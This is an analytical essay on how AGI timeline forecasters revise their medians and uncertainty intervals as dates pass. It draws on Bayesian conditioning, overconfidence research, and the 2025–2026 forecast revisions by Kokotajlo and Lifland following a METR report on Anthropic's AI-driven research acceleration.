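The defense that a forecast was "almost right" can have some merit. In 1995, Quebec voters rejected a sovereignty proposal by about one percentage point, which counts less against someone who had predicted a separatist victory than a landslide would have. But that forecaster should be equally willing to count a narrow success as almost wrong, and few people do this unprompted.

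"Just off on timing" is a legitimate reply if the forecaster had left enough probability on later dates before the miss and now updates her forecast to match. Suppose the forecaster in the first table reaches the end of 2028, her most likely year, without AGI. She had given this outcome a 72% chance, so it can count against her forecast by at most 1.4 to 1. She may reasonably say that AGI is taking longer than her most likely case. But her original forecast now implies a median in early 2034, so it would be inconsistent for her to say that she was off by a year and name 2029.

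The reply is much weaker from someone who gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He left only 5% for everything later, so he can't claim that a longer wait was part of his view all along. The disagreement between people who expect AGI within a few years and those who expect it in several decades is entirely about timing, so an error in timing should make him reconsider.

### Doubling down after a failed prophecy

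*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, suggests that people may become more convinced after a prediction fails. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, an American who had predicted a catastrophic flood for 21 December 1954 and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. The researchers and their assistants joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the most committed members believed more firmly than before and started looking for converts. The case became a standard example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done.

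Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed archival material. He argues that the group had been seeking converts before the date. Afterwards, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. He also accuses the researchers of interfering, such as by inventing psychic messages. He says that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had brought about the study's climactic events.

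If Kelly is right, most of these believers reacted to the failure fairly sensibly. Even if he has misread parts of the archive, a small group containing several undercover researchers is poor evidence of how people normally respond to a missed date, so critics need better evidence to predict that AGI forecasters will double down. Tetlock's research supports the milder claim that experts tend to revise their beliefs too little.

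### Frequent, small revisions

Forecasting tournaments give some idea of how to revise well. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts, while the less skilled tended either to repeat their first estimate or to make rare, large changes.

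Forecasters who make small changes tend to be more accurate partly because good forecasters need smaller corrections. In the same study, their advantage came from better first forecasts. Someone whose first estimate is badly wrong should make a large correction, and won't become accurate just by moving in small steps. Updating often is easier to recommend, although the forecasters who did so also looked at more information, which may explain much of their success.

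Updating an AGI forecast as time passes without AGI produces frequent, small changes. If the forecaster in the first table spreads her chance for 2027 evenly over the year, a month without AGI should lower her 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 to about 49.6%. If she waits until the end of the year to revise, the fall of almost six points looks like a sudden loss of confidence.

Forecasters who make small revisions beyond those required by the passage of time may also be taking in news too slowly, as the economic forecasters Nordhaus studied did. Some news, such as solid evidence that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, justifies a large revision.

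### Longer and shorter windows

A forecaster can revise properly only if her probabilities depend on how much time is left, and many people's probabilities hardly change with it. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a test in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months or within six.

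| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months, if the hazard rate stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate participants in a large tournament. The last column is calculated from the first, and a forecaster could reasonably give a lower figure if she thought the government was in most danger at the start. But the ordinary forecasters gave 40% for the first three months and 41% for all six, which leaves only one percentage point for the second three. These figures imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance (1/60) of falling in the next three, which probably few of them meant.

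Someone who gives an event nearly the same probability of happening within three months as within six may also fail to lower her probability as a deadline approaches. She might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and still say 40% in the middle of 2029, without any news to justify it. This is the same mistake as remaining 80% sure that something is in a desk after finding several of the drawers empty.

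A forecaster can check whether her estimates are consistent by giving probabilities for several windows on the same day. A constant 10% chance a year, for example, implies a 41% chance within five years and 65% within ten. If she would have said about 40% for both, she should decide whether she believes AGI has almost no chance of first arriving in years six to ten and, if not, correct her forecast before any of its dates pass.

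## What happened to published AGI forecasts in 2025 and 2026?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published dates often enough to show how they revise them. Both moved their medians to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. The AGI dates below come from the history of its medians that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, and the other dates come from its later updates. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

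| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| February to April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
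| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher moved one to two years earlier between August and November, and Lifland's moved about three years earlier. Kokotajlo's dates of the end of 2030 and 2027 are for different milestones, so it would be wrong to report them as a change in one forecast within a year.

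For AGI itself, probabilities are easier to compare than medians. In an essay for Forethought, Ord calculated from Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve that AGI had a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a deadline about a year earlier.

Even this comparison isn't exact, because the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland and colleagues decided that all their forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress. They admitted they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had already been assuming it. Some of the change in their forecasts between April and August may therefore come from the new assumption.

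### The reasons they gave

At the start of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 for about two years. He moved it to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would reach top scores on benchmarks and then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had made him more receptive to their argument. In August, after talking with Greenblatt, he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's case for later dates and gave the end of 2029 as his date. By November he was saying "around 2030" because events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*. The last change, to December 2030, may be partly rounding, since the project counts "2030" as the middle of the year.

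Lifland moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025 because two versions of his team's model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. He kept his own date later than the model's in case the model was wrong. In July he moved it to 2033, after the team had corrected the model and METR's trial had found that AI slowed programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model, which replaced the earlier model.

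The model's main input in April 2026 was METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought it was doubling every five and a half months. After seeing new data, Kokotajlo revised this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also switched from three-year to one-year tasks because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That switch removes 1.6 doublings of four months each, which alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to repeated statements by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was close.

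In August they added a simpler method. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today. The method assumes that u − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until u reaches the level of an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo put at 20. With a doubling time of five months,

months to an Automated Coder = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Using 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, gives May 2029, and using the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported gives September 2027. Disagreement about the current value of u therefore shifts the date by 20 months.

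Three methods, based on time horizons, programmer speed-up and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three himself. The team tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though it acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before he chose his inputs.

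Both men tend to revise their medians several times in the same direction before reversing. Lifland's median had already moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 by the end of 2024. Kokotajlo's had moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, though the project had to infer the 2070 from a probability he gave for 2040. Leaving out changes small enough to be rounding, each has made ten revisions and changed direction only twice. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, a forecaster would have a 9% chance of reversing twice or less. This fits Nordhaus's finding that economic forecasters absorb news too slowly, but the evidence is weak because the milestones changed and the two men react to the same news and to each other. Lifland can't remember exactly why he made two of his 2024 revisions, but he thinks one came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

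### What happened to the intervals

In early 2026, according to Ord, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AGI ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, a width of more than 20 years. In August, Lifland and colleagues published these intervals for an Automated Coder, including one for their co-author Brendan Halstead.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
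| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

Kokotajlo's August interval, which spans three years, is for an easier milestone than his earlier interval of more than 20 years, and it assumes that nobody slows AI down. The two cannot be compared like for like, so the difference in width does not mean that his interval shrank. Ord also describes a 2023 forecast by Kokotajlo with the same lopsided shape, but it was for a third milestone, the automation of remote jobs.

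The same wait would affect the three forecasts in the August table differently. Between his lower and upper dates, Kokotajlo's forecast implies an average chance of about 50% a year, both before and after his median, so his interval should stay about as wide as it is if 2027 passes without an Automated Coder. Lifland's dates imply about 20% a year before his median and only 4% a year after it, so each year without an Automated Coder should widen his interval by several years.

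### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from a single report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents on research done by AI alone, and about 15 interviews with staff.

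The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

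METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

The result depends partly on models that outsiders have never used. Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump, with the model called Mythos, and no change in the trend. That is hard to argue once unreleased models are included. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. A single jump brings the forecast AGI date forward once, while a steeper trend brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

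Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make a company equally fast. The two figures can be consistent, because if AI does half of a project's work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

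METR also warned that the index might overstate real progress, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

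METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

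Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models. The story also reports that there was some disagreement within METR's team and that Anthropic was about to go public. Investors might welcome a finding of rapid progress, which is another reason to want the missing evidence.

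### A result that the August model almost ruled out

Lifland and colleagues adopted a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, that acceleration had less than a 4% chance.

Others had also expected less. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But some of the news had been public for six weeks, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Zvi thinks people who made large updates in November should have made most of them earlier.

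The surprise should count less against the model if the measurement is less trustworthy. Suppose a rival view had given the acceleration a 30% chance, against the model's 4%. If the 1.7 were certain, it would favour the rival by 7.5 to 1. But suppose a report like METR's had a 90% chance of appearing if the acceleration was real and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The report's probability would then be 41% on the rival view and 23% on the model, favouring the rival by only 1.8 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but METR's range does extend down to 1.3, and attributing 80% of that smaller gain to AI would make the AI-driven speed-up only about 1.24.

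Lifland and colleagues got the February 2027 date by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7, so it relies on a small, extreme part of a model that had just made a bad prediction. In a typical run that they kept, AI was already as good as a median human researcher at choosing research directions by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited in the August update, give this some support. In those results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at such choices, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

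They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so a problem with those data would affect several of them at once, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The first and third methods assume no further acceleration from automation, and any such acceleration would make the date earlier. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

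Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

### Naam's workplace data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam supports his view that benchmarks are weak evidence about real research with company figures. On real work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is Naam's estimate, which he raised to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The task lengths estimated from the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

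Some of this gap was expected, because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's workplace horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the delay will get longer every year. But five months is a short record, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

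Naam and METR could both be right. AI that reliably handles only short tasks can still double the speed of research if people give it enough of them, and METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. But this would count against the 2027 forecast, because a company can't dismiss its researchers if AI needs someone to divide the work into nine-minute pieces. The doubled pace is evidence of how fast AI is improving, but the workplace data are better evidence of how much more it has to improve.

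Naam also questions whether Anthropic's acceleration applies to AI in general, because much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leading companies. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and says OpenAI has set a better standard of openness.

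### Did other forecasters move the same way?

A chart posted online in spring 2026 tracks people who each published at least two AGI forecasts with some indication of uncertainty. Averages such as Metaculus's can change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. Tracking individuals avoids this problem.

In 2023 and 2024, most of the people on the chart moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. So the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed direction along with the field's.

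The chart is rough because its author accepted different definitions of AGI, even from the same person, rounded the forecasts to four dates, and had to guess some of the 80% intervals. It can show which way people's forecasts moved, but not whether their intervals widened. These forecasters read the same news and often one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

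The differences between forecasters have probably shrunk. Ord notes that since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of remote jobs has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Forecast intervals were still wide in early 2026. Ord's own forecast, for AI that could take over the world and would double the rate of scientific progress, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

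### How many outcomes fell outside the intervals?

Nobody can yet score the AGI dates, but some forecasters also predicted nearer outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts in October. He joined LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in August 2025 and made most of the forecasts for it.

| Forecast | Todd's median | Outcome so far |
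|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | possibly below his forecast |

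By his count, three of the five outcomes were within his intervals, and in the other two, AI had improved faster than he expected. If these were 80% intervals and the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. The score is therefore weak evidence that his intervals were too narrow.

Lehmann's early-resolution bias also inflates the share of underestimates, because the best score on a benchmark can pass a forecast at any time but can't fall short of it until the year ends. The revenue forecast is the most likely to prove too high, and that miss won't count until December is over. But the bias can't explain the size of the FrontierMath error, since AI had almost reached the 97% that Todd expected for 2030.

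He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. He now thinks that, with steady progress, a score that doubled from 2% to 4% should also double from 10% to 20% in the same time, rather than rise only to 12%.

Other forecasters did worse. Most expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an important open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026,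 though confirming the proof could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

By his account, the heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That is a pace multiplier of between one-third and one, where one means events moved as fast as predicted.

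A survey about the end of 2025 avoids the timing problem, because every forecast was for the same date and that date has passed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were mostly good. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. These two clear errors again underestimated progress, but they were much smaller than Todd's.

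Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's effects on the economy than about its benchmark scores. Todd and most others expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. A forecaster who defines AGI by benchmarks therefore has good reason to move her date earlier after these two years, but she has much less reason to if her definition requires AI to replace most workers.

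## Should a forecaster widen the interval further than the calculation does?

When a forecaster's median date passes without AGI, she can condition on that fact, and her interval will widen or narrow depending on the shape of her forecast. Adding more years to the interval after that makes sense only if she learned something from the miss that her original forecast had left out. Many people would add a few years anyway, reasoning that because she was wrong about this date, she should be less sure of the next one.

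### Learning how large the errors are

She may have misjudged the usual size of her errors as well as the date. Suppose she forecasts a series of AI milestones and treats her errors as normally distributed around zero, with an unknown standard deviation. Her estimate of it, the *scale*, is one year. She holds that estimate with four *degrees of freedom*, or about as firmly as if she had worked it out from four earlier errors. If the next milestone arrives e years from her central date, Bayes' rule gives

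new scale² = (degrees of freedom × old scale² + e²) / (degrees of freedom + 1).

An error of three years gives (4 + 9)/5 = 2.6, so the scale rises to 1.61 years. An error of half a year gives (4 + 0.25)/5 = 0.85, so the scale falls to 0.92. The scale stays the same only if the error is one year, the size she expected. Her 80% interval for the next milestone widens from 3.1 years to 4.8 after the large error and narrows to 2.7 after the small one.

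*Managerial Recalibration* (Boutros, Graham and Harvey, 2018), an early draft about stock market forecasts, derives the same condition: the estimated variance should rise if the squared error exceeds the variance the forecaster assumed. An outcome inside the forecaster's interval can meet this condition. A normal 80% interval reaches 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so an outcome 1.1 standard deviations away falls inside it but still raises the estimated variance slightly.

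The size of the change depends on how firmly she held her first estimate. With 40 degrees of freedom instead of four, the three-year error would raise the scale only to 1.09 years. Several moderate errors can have as much effect as one large one. With the original four degrees of freedom, five independent two-year errors would raise the scale to 1.63 years.

The forecaster can't use her AGI forecast in the formula until AGI arrives. If her central date was three years ago, she knows only that her error is at least three years. She can still take her full forecast, including her uncertainty about the scale, and remove the dates that have passed.

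| What she assumed about her errors | 80% width at the start | 80% width three years after the central date |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation is certainly one year | 2.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Standard deviation is about one year, with four degrees of freedom | 3.1 years | 2.8 years |

The forecaster in the first row now expects AGI within months, which is hard to take seriously after such a long wait. She had given a wait this long a chance of only about one in 740. She needs to widen her interval further than the calculation does, because she left out the possibility that her errors were larger than she thought. The forecaster in the second row had given the same wait a chance of one in 50, and her interval has hardly narrowed. She needs no extra width, because conditioning has already shifted her belief towards larger errors.

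### Intervals that were too narrow from the start

Many experiments suggest that most people resemble the first forecaster. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs *overprecision*. Researchers typically ask people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a 90% interval around it. Fewer than half of these intervals contain the right answer. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

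How a researcher asks for an interval greatly affects how often it contains the answer. One method is to ask for a single range that the person is 80% sure contains the answer. Another is to ask separately for a number she is 90% sure is too low and a number she is 90% sure is too high. The two methods should produce the same interval, but in a study cited by *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a blog post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, the single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman's explanation, described in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), is that people draw on more evidence when they have to produce two estimates.

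A four-step method did better still. Experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then stated how confident they were in the range. The resulting 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, according to the study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*.

| 80% intervals | Share containing the outcome | Widening needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
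| One range | 39% | 2.5 times |
| Two separate bounds | 57% | 1.6 times |
| Four-step method | 68.1% | 1.3 times |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors and well-centred intervals. Even under these assumptions, the correction ranges from 30% to 150%, so someone who doesn't know how a forecaster produced her interval can't know how much to widen it. When the statistician Andrew Gelman asked the psychologist Jon Baron about a mathematical remedy, Baron replied that none "will work consistently", though some psychological methods might help a lot. Gelman published the reply in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

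One such method is to ask for a full distribution. In a dissertation, Haran divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each, which reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. AGI forecasters who publish probability curves do something similar, so they might seem to have already avoided overprecision.

In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) doubt that it does. Someone who sees eight boxes may feel obliged to put a few points in each, even for outcomes she thinks are impossible, and this would widen her interval without making her less confident. They therefore measured confidence the same way for everyone. In one study, people predicted how many points an American football team would score. Some then filled in a distribution, and others gave a 90% interval or did neither.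 All rated their confidence and chose whether to bet a 20-cent bonus that their prediction was within five points. Across the ten preregistered studies, filling in a distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect, although Hu and Simmons had expected to confirm the earlier finding that it reduces overconfidence. It apparently made people more confident by reinforcing what they already believed.

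In the same football study, the width of people's intervals had almost no correlation with their willingness to bet, so width may be a poor guide to how sure someone is. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports a related finding by Teigen and Jørgensen that people who had produced 90% intervals later estimated that far fewer of them, for example about half, would contain the answer. A forecaster can check her own interval by asking how many of ten intervals like it she would expect to contain the answer. If she says six, she is only about 60% confident in the interval she labeled 80%.

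*The case for overconfidence is overstated* defends narrow intervals on the grounds that people value information as well as accuracy. A guest who says she will arrive at "5:30ish" is more helpful than one who says between five and eight. One commenter objects that this explains only why people choose narrow ranges in conversation, and that someone who explicitly asks for a 90% interval should get one.

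Expertise alone doesn't correct overconfidence. In another paper called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students for interval estimates about the IT industry and the students' university. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled, so experts' intervals contained the true value no more often than novices' did. A reader of AGI forecasts could reasonably give experts more weight on the median date than on the width of the interval.

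### What executives did after a miss

The best evidence on how people change their intervals after a miss comes from a survey in which financial executives repeatedly forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) found that the return fell within the executives' 80% intervals only 36% of the time. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) put the figure at 31.5% with later data. The average forecast was correct, at 5%, but the average interval was 14 percentage points wide, while past returns implied a width of about 41 points.

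Boutros and colleagues compared 4,643 forecasts with the same executive's forecast a year later. After a miss, executives widened their intervals by an average of two percentage points, or about 16%. After a hit, they narrowed them by 5.6 points. Both changes are in the direction the variance formula implies, but the widening was far too small. Executives who started with the narrowest intervals widened them by only 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for those who started with the widest. Executives also learned less from each miss as they gained experience, and by the ninth forecast they hardly reacted. The most frequent participant gave 44 forecasts, and the average width of that executive's intervals rose from 5 to 13 points over the first 17 and then stayed there.

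In the paper's model, this follows from the same formula. Someone who is too sure that the variance is small gives that estimate too many degrees of freedom, so she starts far from the truth and moves towards it slowly. This is an argument for widening the interval more than feels natural after a miss, at least if the interval was narrow to begin with.

The evidence from executives doesn't justify a standard correction for AGI forecasts, because those forecasts' intervals vary so much in width. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder was three years wide and Lifland's was 43. Almost tripling each, as the executives' intervals required, would give about nine years and about 120. That may be sensible for Kokotajlo's interval, but it would put the upper end of Lifland's around 2150.

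If a forecaster's intervals are too narrow, they were too narrow before her date passed. She should correct the bias when she learns of it, whether or not she has just missed a date, by widening the interval at both ends.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord also wants broad forecasts, but for a reason unrelated to missed dates. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that a narrow range is unreasonable when so many intelligent and informed people have disagreed for so long. Someone who keeps a narrow range must believe that her equally informed peers rarely see the question more clearly than she does, when in fact they do half the time. Many of these peers also come from different fields, and no one person can properly judge all of their evidence.

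Ord adds that most experts' forecasts are broad. In a collection of leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. The pooled forecasts of thousands of AI researchers, surveyed in 2022 and 2023, had intervals that stretched from years to centuries. Ord thinks averaging the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach.

Averaging forecasts can also narrow a forecaster's interval. An equal-weight average of the August 2026 forecasts for an Automated Coder by Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland has an 80% interval that starts in early 2027 and ends somewhere between the early 2050s and about 2060, depending on where Kokotajlo puts his last 10%. This assumes a constant chance per year between each forecaster's published dates. The combined interval is 25 to 33 years wide, so adopting it would make Kokotajlo's interval roughly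 ten times as wide but narrow Lifland's by at least ten years.

Unequal weights seem justified because experts are not equally reliable, but weights close to zero for informed people with different views do not. Todd's comparison of how different groups' near-term forecasts turned out provides some evidence for choosing better experts. But those records cover outcomes a year or two away, and people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special skill at predicting the date of AGI. Economic forecasters' stated uncertainty, for example, was in line with their errors at short horizons but not beyond one year, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog.

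A very wide forecast can still guide decisions, contrary to another objection to widening. Ord's own interval runs from three to 100 years away, but his forecast also includes a chance of about one in five that transformative AI comes within five years. He applies that number to a book that takes about five years to have its effect. The book has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also imagines a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts say it might not.

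A wide interval can guide action if the forecaster publishes the probabilities inside it, but it helps much less if readers see only the two ends. A broad forecast also doesn't require equal preparation for every date. Early arrival would leave less time to prepare, so it may deserve more effort than its probability alone would justify.

Ord's argument supports a wide forecast before any date passes, but not automatically widening it afterwards, because the experts already disagreed before the miss. When a date passes without AGI, a forecaster who has averaged their views should apply ordinary conditioning, which gives more weight to the experts who thought that outcome likely, as with Anna and Ben.

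### Evidence must reduce variance on average

If a forecaster plans to become less certain whatever happens, something is wrong with her current forecast. By the law of total variance,

variance now = average variance after the news + variance of the mean date across the possible news.

The last term can't be negative, so the average variance after the news can't exceed the variance now. If it did, she would be too confident now, given how uncertain she expects to be afterward.

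The law applies to the average over all possible news, so a single piece of news can still increase the variance. For the earlier forecaster who put 98% on 2027 and split the rest between 2028 and 2060, the variance rises from 10.8 to 256 if 2027 passes without AGI. But she gave this only a 2% chance, and in the other 98% of cases AGI arrives in 2027 and the variance falls to zero. The average variance afterwards is therefore 2% of 256, or 5.1, about half the original 10.8.

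Manzan, in *Are Professional Forecasters Bayesian?*, tests a related property of economic forecasts. If forecasters learn by Bayes' rule, their expected uncertainty should decline as the horizon shortens. Economists forecast inflation for a fixed year, and data for that year keep coming in. AGI has no fixed date, so a forecaster can wait a decade and be no closer to the event. The variance of her forecast must still fall on average, but that average includes the cases in which AGI has arrived.

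A forecaster who widens her interval after every surprise must therefore be willing to narrow it after results close to what she expected. The executives did this, arguably too much. In AI, people more often become less confident after an unexpected result than more confident after an expected one. If she widens her interval whether a milestone arrives early, late or on time, she should have started with a wider one.

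### Counting the same miss twice

Widening the interval further can also count the same evidence twice. After four years without AGI, the forecaster with a fast and a slow view had cut her probability for the fast view to 22%, and her interval had grown to 58 years. Suppose she now decides that those four years should make her doubt the fast view, and updates on them again as if they were new evidence. Her probability for the fast view falls to under 8%, her median moves almost five years later, from year 16.9 to year 21.7, and her interval grows to 62 years.

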